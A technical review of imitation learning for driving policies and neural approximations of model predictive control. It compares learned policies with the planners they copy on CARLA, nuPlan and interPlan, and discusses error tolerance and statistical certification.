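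This is shortcut learning, in which the network relies on something that predicts the right answer in the data but doesn't cause it. Real policies aren't this extreme, but they can use the car's own motion as a similar shortcut. The policy of Codevilla and colleagues that had trouble pulling away after a stop is an example. In a version of PDM-Open without the centre line, Dauner and colleagues found that adding two seconds of the car's past motion raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered the reactive closed-loop score from 51 to 38.

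Leaving out the car's motion is a crude remedy, because a driver needs to know how fast the car is going. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) show that whether this information does harm depends on the training method. They gave policies the car's speed, acceleration, steering angle and rate of turn. On nuPlan with replayed traffic, this lowered the score of a behaviour-cloning transformer from 61.25 to 54.76, but raised the score of a small network trained by letting it drive from 78.79 to 90.38. Such training discourages the shortcut of repeating the last action, because a policy that does this soon drifts away from the expert and loses reward.

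### Training the policy while it drives

The training method of Canevaro and colleagues rewards the policy for where the car ends up, not for matching individual decisions. The policy drives through a recorded scene while the other vehicles replay their paths. At each step it receives

reward = 0.7·exp(−δ/3κ) + 0.3·exp(−Δv/4)

where δ is the distance between the car and the expert's recorded position at that moment, κ is the distance the expert covered since the previous step, and Δv is the difference in speed. Dividing by κ allows larger deviations at higher speeds. The run ends with a penalty if the car hits something, leaves the road or departs too far from the expert's speed. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, then adjusts the network to collect more reward.

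On the nuPlan validation scenarios with reactive traffic, closed-loop training scored 86.51, compared with 32.36 for behaviour cloning using the same network and 83.31 for the best earlier imitation planner. Increasing the network from 112,000 to 8.7 million parameters added only about 3 points under behaviour cloning, while switching to closed-loop training added more than 50 at every size tested.

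The experts in those recordings are human, but closed-loop training also had a large advantage in a simpler motorway simulator where the expert was a planner, the built-in IDM. The behaviour-cloning policy crashed or left the road in 48.7% of runs, compared with 7.3% after closed-loop training. The first figure varied by about 21 percentage points between training runs, so its exact size means little. Canevaro and colleagues had also removed the planner's own failed runs, about a quarter of the total, from the training data, so the policy learned from better driving than the planner's overall record.

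To test more directly how errors compound, they added random noise to the steering and acceleration commands. Their policy still scored above 82 with reactive traffic. Diffusion Planner, an imitation planner, fell from 82.80 without noise to nearly 40, although half its training samples started from disturbed positions.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, keep supervised learning but train on situations from the policy's own failures. Their policy picks one of 4,096 stored trajectories. They let it drive, go back through the four seconds before each crash or road departure, and score the alternative trajectories by safety, progress, comfort and similar rules. They also use near misses and clear conflicts with the expert's behaviour. If no stored trajectory is acceptable, they discard the situation as unrecoverable. Otherwise, the best alternatives become training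 labels.

On 272 difficult nuPlan scenarios with replayed traffic, five rounds of this raised the score from 60.67 to 83.51. Collisions fell sharply after the first round, but the progress score dropped from 94.81 to 74.68, which suggests the policy had become overly cautious. Later rounds restored most of the progress.

Two comparisons show where the gain came from. Further training on the human recordings of the same scenarios raised the score only from 60.67 to 60.79. Training on the policy's own situations, with labels that steered back towards the recorded path, raised it to 67.34, after which it declined. Once the car is well away from the recorded position, the human's trajectory may no longer be sensible or even possible to follow. Labels from a planner avoid this problem.

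However, Gong and colleagues corrected and scored the policy on the same scenarios. The result shows that a policy can learn to avoid mistakes that engineers have already seen, but it is much weaker evidence about mistakes they haven't seen. The score with reactive traffic also rose, from 65.25 to 78.38, but that test used the same 272 scenes.

Arasteh and colleagues also isolated the effect of the situations. They trained their network to prefer any trajectory that broke no safety or traffic rule. This training hardly changed the success rate in CARLA when the situations came from the planner's recordings (48.69% to 49.23%), but it raised the rate to 72.25% when they came from the policy's own failures, still short of the planner's 84.29%.

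### What DAgger does not fix

Every situation that DAgger labels still comes from the simulator. If no simulated child ever runs out from between parked cars, the training data will contain no example of the planner braking for one. The policy could agree with the planner perfectly in ten million simulated situations and still have no useful training for this case.

DAgger doesn't make rare situations more common in the training data either. If dense traffic makes up 0.5% of the simulated driving, about 50 of every 10,000 new labels come from it, much as in ordinary recordings, so engineers have to request more crowded scenes deliberately. Foster and colleagues construct an extreme case in which visiting one state would immediately show which of two policies is right. Neither the expert nor a policy that imitates it ever visits that state, so DAgger learns no faster than behaviour cloning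 in this case, while a method that deliberately goes there learns the answer almost at once.

The behaviour of simulated traffic also matters. Dauner and colleagues point out that replayed cars ignore the vehicle the policy is driving and so behave too aggressively, while nuPlan's reactive cars stick to the centre of their lanes and are unrealistically passive. Canevaro and colleagues need replayed traffic for training, because the expert's recorded path stops being a valid reference once other drivers respond to something the expert didn't do. But drivers in dense traffic constantly respond to one another, for example when merging, so replayed traffic is probably least realistic there, which is also where the policy most needs practice.

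Their results are consistent with this. On the difficult scenarios, the policy's overall score was 76.69 with replayed traffic and 74.51 with reactive traffic. In scenes near multiple vehicles, the score fell from 77.52 to 60.06. With 272 scenarios spread over 14 types, that category probably contains only about twenty scenes, too few to measure the size of the drop reliably.

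## How far do learned driving policies fall short of the planners they copy?

The clearest measurements of this gap come from the CARLA simulator, where a planner and the policy that copies it can drive the same routes under the same rules. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth et al., 2025) modified a strong CARLA planner to make its decisions easier to copy, then trained a new policy to imitate it. The policy's score almost matched the planner's on short routes, but was less than a tenth of the original planner's on long routes in an unfamiliar town.

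### The planner, the policy and the scoring

The original planner, PDM-Lite, is a set of hand-written rules with full access to the simulator's data. It searches the road map for a route and draws a path along it with a point every ten centimetres. Where a parked car or roadworks block the path, it shifts the path sideways or into another lane. It chooses a speed using the speed limit, the IDM car-following formula and a forecast of whether the car's outline will overlap with another road user's. The LEAD planner is Nguyen and colleagues' modified version of these rules.

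The policy, TransFuser v6 (TFv6), learned by behaviour cloning from 73 hours of the LEAD planner's driving. It predicts a path and a speed from camera, radar and LiDAR data, along with a few target points, which are coordinates along the route. LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses.

CARLA's main metric, the driving score, is the percentage of a route completed multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. In the *Supplementary Material for LEAD*, Nguyen and colleagues give the multipliers as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a static object and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle scores 60. The success rate is stricter because it counts only routes completed without any infraction.

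Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one staged hazard. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about two kilometres. TFv5, the predecessor of TFv6, was trained to imitate PDM-Lite.

| Driver | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate | Longest6 driving score | Longest6 route completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFv5 | 83.5 | 67.3% | 23 | 70% |
| TFv6, cameras only | 91.6 | 79.5% | 43 | 85% |
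| TFv6, best version | 95.2 | 86.8% | 62 | 91% |
| PDM-Lite | 97.0 | 92.3% | 73 | 100% |
| LEAD planner | 96.8 | 96.6% | 73 | 93% |

On Bench2Drive, the best TFv6 is only 1.6 points behind the LEAD planner in driving score, but it fails on 13.2% of routes, compared with 3.4% for the planner. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an infraction near the end of a short route lowers the score only slightly. That is true if the infraction ends the drive, but a collision with a vehicle lowers the score by 40% wherever it happens.

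Another reason is that the planner seems to fail rarely but almost completely, which lowers its average towards the policy's. A route without infractions scores 100, so the policy's failed routes must have averaged about 64, roughly the score after one collision. The planner's failed routes must have averaged only about 6, perhaps because it got stuck early on.

In terms of distance, the policy fails about once every 1.1 kilometres and the planner about once every 4.4. These figures can't predict failures on ordinary roads, which don't have a staged hazard every 150 metres, but their ratio is more informative than comparing 95.2 with 96.8. Averages also hide differences between types of hazard. In an earlier set of results in the supplement, TFv6 scores 98% on overtaking and 92% on emergency braking, but 40% on giving way, the same as TFv5.

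### Long routes in an unseen town

The Town13 test has 20 routes that average 12.39 kilometres and contain roughly 100 hazards each. Developers may not train on data from that town. Ordinary driving scores are misleading over such distances, because a car that finishes a route after hitting two vehicles scores 36, less than the 50 it would get for stopping halfway without an infraction. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use a normalised driving score, which adjusts the infraction penalty for the distance driven.

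On this measure, the learned policy TFv6 scored 4.04 and the planner PDM-Lite scored 58.50. TFv6 completed 40% of the average route, and PDM-Lite completed 83%. When Nguyen and colleagues included Town13 in the training data, TFv6's score rose to 14.65, so unfamiliar streets explain only about a fifth of the gap.

Much of the rest may come from the length of the routes. On Bench2Drive, TFv6 fails on about 13% of hazards and PDM-Lite on about 8%. If those rates held on Town13 and every failure were a collision with a vehicle, a completed route would score 0.6¹³, or 0.13 out of 100, for the policy and 0.6⁸, or 1.7, for the planner. The scores would differ by a factor of thirteen, although the failure rates differ by less than a factor of two. The actual driving scores before normalisation, 3.52 and 36.30, differ by a factor of ten.

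The gap between a learned policy and the planner it copies looks much larger on long routes than on short ones. A safety assessment needs failure rates per kilometre and per hazard, which depend much less on route length.

### Changing the planner to help the policy

Nguyen and colleagues argue that part of the gap comes from decisions the policy cannot copy, such as braking for a pedestrian hidden from every camera. The LEAD planner ignores road users outside the cameras' view and obeys traffic lights only when they are in view. It also slows down before junctions where parked cars or buildings block the view.

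PDM-Lite also receives every vehicle's exact speed. Suppose it has to turn across the path of an oncoming car 40 metres away, and the turn takes 3.6 seconds. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, it arrives after 4 seconds and the planner goes. At 12 metres per second, the car arrives after 3.3 seconds and the planner waits. The policy receives almost the same picture in both cases, but with opposite labels.

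The LEAD planner is less sensitive to such small differences. When it checks for collisions during a turn like this, it doubles the length, width and height of the other vehicles' outlines, so it tends to wait whenever the gap is tight. PDM-Lite often braked late for pedestrians because it could predict exactly when it had to, whereas the LEAD planner stops once a moving pedestrian takes up enough pixels in the camera image. The LEAD planner also drives more slowly in rain, fog and darkness, though its combined speed reductions never exceed 1.75 metres per second.

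To test these changes, Nguyen and colleagues trained the old TFv5 network on the LEAD planner's driving, with the same amount of data and town coverage as before. Its driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive. The planner itself scored 73 on Longest6.

The planner scored just as well with less information because it rarely needed such fine judgement to avoid a crash. A planner with perfect knowledge can pass another car with very little room to spare, but it does just as well when it leaves more room. The policy makes larger errors, so it benefits from the extra room. It also benefits from labels that depend on things it can see. The experiment doesn't separate these two benefits.

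The planner completed 93% of the average Longest6 route, compared with 100% for PDM-Lite, but drove more of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction.

The last mismatch is in the route information. The planner follows a dense path, while TFv5 receives one target point at a time, sometimes far away. If the point lay in the next lane or inside an obstacle, the policy steered straight at it regardless of traffic. If the point was behind the car, as can happen on a roundabout, the planned path could become incoherent.

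Nguyen and colleagues traced part of this to a small module at the end of the network, which adjusted the finished path using the target point. Removing the module and feeding in the target point alongside the sensor data raised the Longest6 score from 34.1 to 40.7, and giving the policy the previous, current and next target points raised it to 42.1. More data, more sensors and a larger network account for the rest of the rise to 62. However, once the policy stopped snapping back towards target points, it strayed from its route more often, which suggests that this shortcut had been hiding a weak ability to recover.

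This problem also affects policies that copy people. KE:SAI trains its November 2026 model without target points until the last stage, and then includes them in only 25% of the samples, so that the policy still has to use its view of the road.

### What the remaining gap consists of

Poor perception explains some of the remaining gap. Adding LiDAR to TFv6, with the same network and cameras, raised its Bench2Drive success rate from 79.5% to 85.6%. *TaCarla* (2026) gives a more direct comparison on routes in Town13. PlanT, a learned policy that receives the exact positions of other road users, had a driving score of 53, while DiffusionDrive and an older TransFuser, which work from sensors, scored 22 and 17. These routes differ from the ones Nguyen and colleagues used, so the scores aren't comparable with TFv6's.

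Even with exact positions, PlanT scored only 53. Training it only on samples with a rarity score above zero raised its score to 59, which fits the earlier evidence that ordinary driving data contain too few hard cases. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of TFv6's remaining gap to behaviour cloning, including compounding errors.

The choice of planner matters too. On Bench2Drive, two widely used policies, UniAD and VAD, copy Think2Drive, a privileged planner trained by reinforcement learning. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes noise in Think2Drive's demonstrations to this training, and LEAD's rule-based planner largely avoids such noise. TFv6 now outscores Think2Drive on Bench2Drive, 95.2 to 91.9, even though it uses only sensor data.

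### Results since LEAD

By November 2026, policies built on LEAD had nearly matched the LEAD planner's driving score on Bench2Drive. *MOVER* (2026) reports an average score of 96.5 over three training runs, compared with 96.8 for the planner. Its success rate, reported for only one run, was 90.0%, which is 6.6 points below the planner's. The new method added little to the driving score, since the policy it builds on had already reached 96.3.

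Other systems exceed the planner's score by adding rules. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left several trained policies unchanged and added hand-designed skills that take over steering or speed in situations such as merging or passing an obstacle. On a newer set of Bench2Drive routes, this raised the success rate of a policy called AutoMoT from 66.4% to 93.2%, above the LEAD planner's 87.3%. But they had refined the skills using records of drives on the same benchmark. On Longest6, which they used only for testing, AutoMoT's driving score rose from 25 to 52, still below the 73 that both planners reached in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

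Bench2Drive may also overstate how well learned policies drive, because its routes are short and run through towns used in the policies' training (*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, 2026). In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem in the controller that converts planned paths into steering. In some scenarios, the controller replaced the policy's steering with an angle towards the route's target point in more than half of all frames.

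With this switched off on ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's barely changed. A dummy driver that used no sensor data, kept a constant speed and steered towards the target points scored 48.6. TFv6 wasn't tested, so the effect on its results is unknown. Anyone comparing a policy with its planner should check that the policy itself is steering.

Fail2Drive tests how policies handle unfamiliar hazards by pairing ordinary routes with altered versions on the same roads. On the project's code page, Nguyen and colleagues report a success rate for TFv6 of 93.3% on the ordinary routes and 70.7% on the altered ones. The failure rate more than quadrupled, while the driving score fell only from 90.2 to 79.5. The same page shows that small engineering choices can matter a lot on long routes. When the researchers removed three hand-written additions to the policy, including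 a smoothing filter, the version trained on all towns doubled its driving score on Town13, from about 5 to 10, and lost a point on Bench2Drive.

### Dense traffic on interPlan

CARLA's overall scores don't isolate dense traffic. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduces interPlan, a test that partly does. It has 80 closed-loop scenarios, made by adding obstacles, vehicles, pedestrians or new destinations to recorded nuPlan scenes. Thirty require lane changes, ten each in low, medium and high traffic density. The maximum spacing between vehicles is 100 metres at low density, 50 at medium and 33 at high. Some simulated drivers brake as soon as the car being tested starts to enter their lane, and others react only once it has fully merged.

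The scores below run from 0 to 100. Those for PlanTF, Pluto and Diffusion Planner come from Fan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SAH-Drive*.

| Driver | Type | All 80 scenarios | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 24 | 41 | 22 | 17 |
| DTPP | learned | 25 | 40 | 36 | 34 |
| PlanTF | learned | 33 | 50 | 40 | 73 |
| Pluto | learned | 48 | 47 | 47 | 68 |
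| IDM with lane changes | rules | 31 | 71 | 21 | 70 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 62 | 62 | 62 |

Diffusion Planner and DTPP get worse as traffic gets denser, but PlanTF and Pluto score best in the densest traffic. With ten scenarios per column, one crash can move a score by up to ten points, so most of these differences are weak evidence. The rule-based IDM with lane changes scored 71, 21 and 70, which is hard to explain by density alone.

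The scoring also rewards caution. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so it never reached the goal lane, but it still scored 62 at every density. A car that attempts the change can score up to 100 if it succeeds but gets 0 if it causes a collision, so trying raises the expected score only if the chance of success is above about 62%. Hallgarten and colleagues also report goal-lane and collision results separately, which is more informative. DTPP reached the goal lane in 33% of the lane-change scenarios and avoided collisions in 93%. PDM-Open, another learned planner, reached it in 40% but avoided collisions in only 43%.

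All the learned planners in the table copy human drivers recorded in nuPlan, whereas TFv5 and TFv6 copy planners, as does SimLingo, another leading CARLA policy. The interPlan results therefore give some evidence of how learned driving copes with dense traffic, but they don't measure how far a copy falls short of its own planner in such traffic. A perfect copy of PDM-Closed would score 62 in all three columns and never change lanes.

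### When the planner is wrong

PDM-Closed scores 92 on ordinary nuPlan scenarios but 42 on interPlan, where it scores 0 at accident sites, 9 when it has to overtake a parked car through the oncoming lane, and 18 at construction zones. It follows the centre of its lane and can shift only slightly to either side, so it usually stops behind anything that blocks the way.

PDM-Closed also scored 48 with jaywalking pedestrians, worse than the much simpler IDM at 66. According to Hallgarten and colleagues, PDM-Closed compares possible speeds over only the next two seconds, and in two scenarios it could no longer avoid a collision by the time the pedestrian came within that window. In another, it swerved past the pedestrians at high speed instead of waiting.

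The LEAD planner's success rate was 96.6% on the original Bench2Drive routes but 87.3% on the newer ones, which cover the same 44 types of interaction. The new routes don't seem to be harder overall, because SimLingo and TFv5 did slightly better on them than on the old ones. The planner's rules may fit the original routes too closely, although changes in the benchmark could also explain the drop.

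A weak planner can be improved before a policy is trained to imitate it. Fan and colleagues combined PDM-Closed with a learned generator of alternative paths and a rule for choosing between them. This raised the overall interPlan score from 42 to 64 and the overtaking score from 9 to 78, but the jaywalking score stayed about the same. Diffusion-ES, which searches through learned trajectories without PDM-Closed, scored 52 on overtaking but only 13 on jaywalking. Diffusion-ES also takes about five seconds to plan one trajectory, so only a faster copy could run in a vehicle, and that copy would also learn its behavior around pedestrians.

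### Safe and unsafe planners and policies

In any situation, the planner and policy can each be safe or unsafe, and each combination calls for a different response.

| Planner | Policy | Example | Engineering response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Both wait for a pedestrian, but the policy stops two metres earlier | Accept the difference, and adjust the disagreement measure if it counts this as an error |
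| Safe | Unsafe | The planner goes round a parked car, but the policy steers at a target point inside it | If the policy's inputs contain enough information, add similar scenes to the training data or change the network. Otherwise, add sensors or make the planner more cautious |
| Unsafe | Safe | The planner swerves past pedestrians at high speed, but the policy waits | Keep the policy's behaviour, correct the planner and replace the faulty labels before training again |
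| Unsafe | Unsafe | The planner notices a pedestrian too late to stop, and the policy does the same | Correct the planner, then relabel and retrain. Until then, exclude such situations from the ODD or rely on a fallback |

A disagreement rate does not help sort situations into these rows. It counts as agreement a case where the policy and the planner hit the pedestrian in the same way, and it counts as an error a case where the policy improves on the planner by waiting instead of swerving. Engineers need a separate test of each driver's behaviour, such as whether it caused a collision or broke a traffic rule.

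Overall failure rates at least limit how often each combination of outcomes can occur. On the original Bench2Drive routes, TFv6 fails on 13.2% and the LEAD planner on 3.4%, so both can fail on at most 3.4%. The policy must therefore fail where the planner succeeds on 9.8% to 13.2% of routes, or about 22 to 29 of the 220, which means most of its failures there come from imperfect copying. On the newer routes, TFv5 fails on 30.0% and the LEAD planner on 12.7%, so the planner's own faults could account for up to two-fifths of the policy's failures. Publishing route-by-route results for both drivers would give exact counts.

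### Doing better than the planner

Pure imitation gives a policy no reason to correct the planner's mistakes. Reinforcement learning can provide one by rewarding good outcomes. Lu, Fu and colleagues, mostly at Waymo, showed in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) how to combine the two. Their training objective has roughly this form:

maximise E[total reward when the policy drives] + λ · E[log π(a | s)]

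The first term rewards the policy for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The second is ordinary imitation, where π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking the expert's recorded action a in situation s. The weight λ controls how closely the policy follows the expert. Combining the two terms reduced failures in the most difficult scenarios by more than 38% compared with imitation alone. The experts were human drivers, so this did not test whether a policy can outperform a planner.

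The motorway experiment of Canevaro and colleagues comes closer to one. Their policy failed in 7.3% of runs, compared with about a quarter for the rule-based planner it learned from. The figures come from different sets of runs, so the comparison is rough. Part of the improvement probably comes from leaving the planner's failed runs out of the training data, but this is a useful step in itself because it is easy when a simulator can detect the failures.

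A policy that performs better than its planner has to disagree with it sometimes. If the planner makes the wrong decision 0.5% of the time, a policy that is always right will disagree with it at least 0.5% of the time, while a perfect copy will never disagree and will repeat every mistake. So engineers who use reinforcement learning after imitation can't treat a rising disagreement rate as a sign of failure. They also can't assume the new decisions are better, because the policy may have learned to exploit something the reward leaves out.

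Developers have to test a new policy on difficult scenes that were not used in its training. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which fine-tunes motion planners through self-play, does this with an extension of interPlan built for the purpose. The scenarios vary traffic density and how assertively other drivers behave, and they focus on rare dangers from which a car can still recover. If a crash were unavoidable, the test could not show whether the policy was better than its planner, because both would crash.

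## How much error can a planner be designed to tolerate?

For some planners, engineers can specify exactly how closely a policy has to match the planner to be safe. They choose a tolerated error in advance and design the planner so that the vehicle stays safe even if every action is wrong by up to that amount. Then they check that the policy's error stays below it. Success rates can show whether the policy or the planner drives better, but they don't provide this limit.

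*Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) develops this method for MPC and tests it on a simulated chemical reactor. The reactor has two variables, temperature and concentration, and one control, the flow of coolant. This problem is far simpler than driving, so a reader can follow every step of the argument.

### Leaving room for the error

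A planner can be designed to tolerate error by giving it a stricter limit than the real one, which control engineers call constraint tightening. For example, a car might have to stay at least 50 centimetres from the kerb. If the planner aims for exactly 50, any error towards the kerb breaks the rule, but if it aims for 70, the car can be up to 20 centimetres closer than planned and still comply.

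The necessary margin is harder to calculate than this suggests, because the policy's errors are in its actions, such as steering, and their effects build up. Call the tolerated error η. Suppose a steering error of η moves the car at most 1 centimetre sideways per decision, and the planner's corrections remove 10% of any existing deviation each time. After k decisions, the deviation in centimetres is at most

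1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.9ᵏ)/(1 − 0.9)

This comes to 6.5 centimetres after ten decisions and never exceeds 10. A planner that keeps an extra 10 centimetres of clearance is therefore safe against any sequence of errors no larger than η, even if they all point towards the kerb. Hertneck and colleagues use a tightening of the same form.

The result depends heavily on the corrections. Without them, the deviation could reach 50 centimetres after 50 decisions, or 11.6 metres if deviations also grew by 10% per decision. According to Hertneck and colleagues, an earlier design with a cruder limit on how errors grow would have tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ in the same reactor, a tolerance no network could learn to meet.

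With the margin in place, the policy has to satisfy one condition at every state x that it may reach:

|policy's action at x − planner's action at x| ≤ η

If there are several controls, the condition applies to the largest difference. Hertneck and colleagues prove that a system that meets the condition never breaks its constraints and settles close to its target. A steering angle of 2.31 degrees instead of 2.30 no longer counts as a failure to match the planner. Compounding errors are no longer a threat either, because the margin allows for an error of η at every decision.

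The reactor example uses η = 0.0051. The coolant flow ranges from 0 to 2, so the policy may be wrong by up to about 0.25% of that range.

### Checking whole trajectories

Hertneck and colleagues trained a small network on 1.6 million of the planner's decisions, taken from a fine grid of reactor states. Training does not guarantee that the network meets the condition between grid points, so they tested the network statistically.

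Each test starts the reactor in a random state and lets the policy control it until it comes close to the target, where a simple controller with its own safety proof could take over. At every step, the planner also computes an action, and the trajectory passes only if the policy's action never differs from the planner's by more than η. Because the policy is in control, the test covers the states that its own errors lead to. The trajectories are independent because their starting states are, and treating each trajectory as one sample avoids counting hundreds of nearly identical frames as separate evidence.

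Let m be the true share of trajectories that would pass and m̂ the share that passed among p tests. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of independent samples can stray from its true value, gives

P(|m̂ − m| ≥ h) ≤ 2·exp(−2ph²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.01, for 99% confidence, gives h = √(ln 200 / (2p)). Hertneck and colleagues ran p = 34,980 trajectories, so h is 0.0087. Of these, 99.87% passed, and 0.9987 − 0.0087 = 0.99. They could therefore claim, with 99% confidence, that the policy stays within the tolerated error on at least 99% of trajectories.

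The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core PC. The finished network needed 3 milliseconds per decision, compared with 710 milliseconds for the planner.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when failures are this rare. About 45 trajectories failed, and an exact binomial calculation would put the failure rate below roughly 0.2%, instead of 1%. With no failures, the exact calculation needs about 460 trajectories to support the 99% claim, while Hoeffding's inequality needs about 26,500. The extra trajectories take a lot of computation when every step requires running a slow planner.

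Hertneck and colleagues' procedure keeps adding trajectories until the test passes, and retrains the network if it never does. But Hoeffding's inequality applies only when the number of trajectories is fixed in advance, and repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck. The exact calculation leaves such a large margin here that this hardly matters, but an assessor should ask how many attempts failed before one passed.

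### What the 99% covers

The 99% refers to trajectories whose starting states come from a distribution the engineers chose. For the reactor, they drew these states uniformly from all states in which the planner has a solution. The guarantee doesn't specify where the other 1% lies.

If dense traffic made up 0.5% of the starting states, a policy could exceed the tolerated error in every dense scene and still meet the 99% requirement.

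Here too, engineers can test dense traffic separately, by drawing a second set of starting states only from it.

A trajectory can fail without causing a crash, because staying within the tolerated error is sufficient for safety but not necessary. A policy may exceed that error on an empty road, for example, without harm. Still, a vehicle that begins a hundred manoeuvres a day and fails in 1% of them would go outside its guarantee about once a day.

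The proof also requires a correct model of the system. The simulated reactor matches its model exactly, but worn tyres and crosswinds make a real car deviate from its model, and these deviations use up part of the same margin.

### The price of a larger tolerance

A larger η makes the network easier to train and the planner more cautious. In the reactor example from Hertneck and colleagues, the state may stray up to 0.2 from its target in either variable. With their published constants, tolerating an error of a quarter of one per cent of the control range tightens this limit to about 0.145 by the end of the 180-step planning horizon, a reduction of more than a quarter. Since the tightening is roughly proportional to η, a tolerance about 3.6 times as large, still under 1% of the control range, would reduce the limit to zero by the end of the horizon.

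The same trade-off applies to cars. A planner that keeps 30 extra centimetres on each side won't enter a gap with only 25 to spare. If it has no other safe plan, its optimisation problem has no solution, and the guarantee, which covers only states with a solution, doesn't apply. Crowded streets have many tight gaps, so the tolerance a planner can be designed for is probably smallest in dense traffic, where the policy also tends to have the least training data.

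Driving more slowly helps because a given steering error then moves the car less far sideways before the next decision. But engineers have to build this caution into the planner before training starts, and can't choose η afterwards to fit the trained network.

### From the reactor to real machines

Real machines don't follow their models exactly. Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2020), in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, therefore divide the tolerance for a robot arm into two parts:

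total tolerance = allowance for errors in the model + allowance for errors in the copy

A better model leaves more of the total error tolerance for the policy. They also compare the states that the two actions would produce one step later, rather than the actions themselves, so an action error that barely moves the arm uses little of the tolerance. The same idea would suit a car, where one degree of steering matters far more at 100 km/h than in a car park.

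With these margins in the planner, the arm never came close to hitting an obstacle in thousands of runs, and Nubert and colleagues describe its operation as safe but conservative.

The network that imitated the planner was harder to certify. It took 11 numbers as input, eight for the arm's state and three for the target position, and learned from about 50 million examples. To simplify learning, Nubert and colleagues dropped the obstacles and kept only the rule against the arm hitting itself. Even so, the network met the tolerance at only about 90% of sampled points. If errors at successive steps were independent, only 35% of ten-step trajectories would meet it at every step. They acknowledge that this is too low for a high-probability guarantee on whole trajectories.

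No failures were seen in the experiments with the network. This is encouraging, but it is ordinary test evidence, not the guarantee that was the study's goal. The network also followed moving targets better than the planner because it responded within 40 milliseconds, while the planner took 400 to 800. An imperfect copy can therefore outperform the original by being faster.

*Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) got closer on a machine with four state variables that needs a new decision every millisecond. The network's error stayed below 2% from start to finish in 97.99% of more than 35,000 test trajectories. Hoeffding's inequality gives 99% confidence that the true share is at least 97.1%. But the planner has soft constraints, which it may break for a penalty, and it keeps no extra margin for copying errors.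 Staying below 2% therefore shows that the network copies the planner closely, but doesn't prove that the tool is safe.

### A bound for every state

Sampling always leaves some states untested. Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, derive an error bound that holds everywhere, using the smoothness of the planner and the network. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. Let L₁ be this constant for the planner and L₂ for the network. Let a be the largest error at any training point, and δ the greatest distance from any state to the nearest training point. Then, at every state,

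error ≤ a + (L₁ + L₂)·δ

Between any state and the nearest training point, the planner's action changes by at most L₁δ and the network's by at most L₂δ. The two actions differ by at most a at the training point, so they differ by at most a + (L₁ + L₂)δ at the original state. Engineers can therefore choose the tolerated error η first and then work out how closely to space the training data. This guarantee doesn't depend on a starting distribution or leave 1% of cases unexplained.

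The difficulty is the amount of data required. Halving the grid spacing requires about four times as many points with two variables and about a million times as many with twenty. Hertneck and colleagues' grid had about 1,600 points along each of its two axes. The same spacing with four variables would require more than six trillion points.

Even with only two state variables, the error bound can be too loose to be useful. Alsmeier and colleagues trained two networks on 350 points to swing up a simulated pendulum. The smoother network had a Lipschitz constant of 208. With that constant, the formula gives an error bound of at least 30 newton-metres for any arrangement of 350 points over the pendulum's range of states. In the simulated run, that network's output differed from the planner's by at most 0.65 newton-metres.

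Both networks got the pendulum upright, but the ordinary network broke the constraints in 46.5% of time steps and the smoother one in 39.6%. The planner in that test had no tightened constraints, so this result doesn't contradict the theory. A bound on the copying error is useful only if the planner can tolerate an error of that size.

*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) combines the error bound with a robust planner and demonstrates the result on a simulated reactor with four variables. The planner leaves part of its control range unused, so the network's action stays within the limits even when it differs from the planner's by η. The paper also relaxes the smoothness requirement, so the planner's actions need to vary smoothly only near the states that the system passes through.

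However, their tightening does not account for corrections along the planned trajectory. The margin after n steps is proportional to (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1), where L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing deviation. If L is 1.1, an error of 1 centimetre per decision can grow to 11.6 metres after 50 decisions, as in the earlier example. They note that such margins can leave the planner without a solution when the horizon is long.

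### When the planner's answer jumps

A smoothness bound fails where the planner switches abruptly between two answers. Suppose it steers 5 degrees left around a box from one position, and 5 degrees right from a position a millimetre away. The output of an ordinary network changes continuously, so near the switch its error must reach about 5 degrees, half the size of the jump. More data can narrow the affected region but can't remove it. The network therefore can't meet a tolerance of less than 5 degrees everywhere, and a planner designed to tolerate a larger error might be unable to pass the box.

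Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control*, stop asking the network to match the planner's particular choice. Their loss for an action is

loss = cost of this step + estimated cost of the best continuation from the next state

A second network learns the estimate from the planner's optimal costs. Passing a box on the opposite side from the planner then incurs a small penalty, while steering into it incurs a large one.

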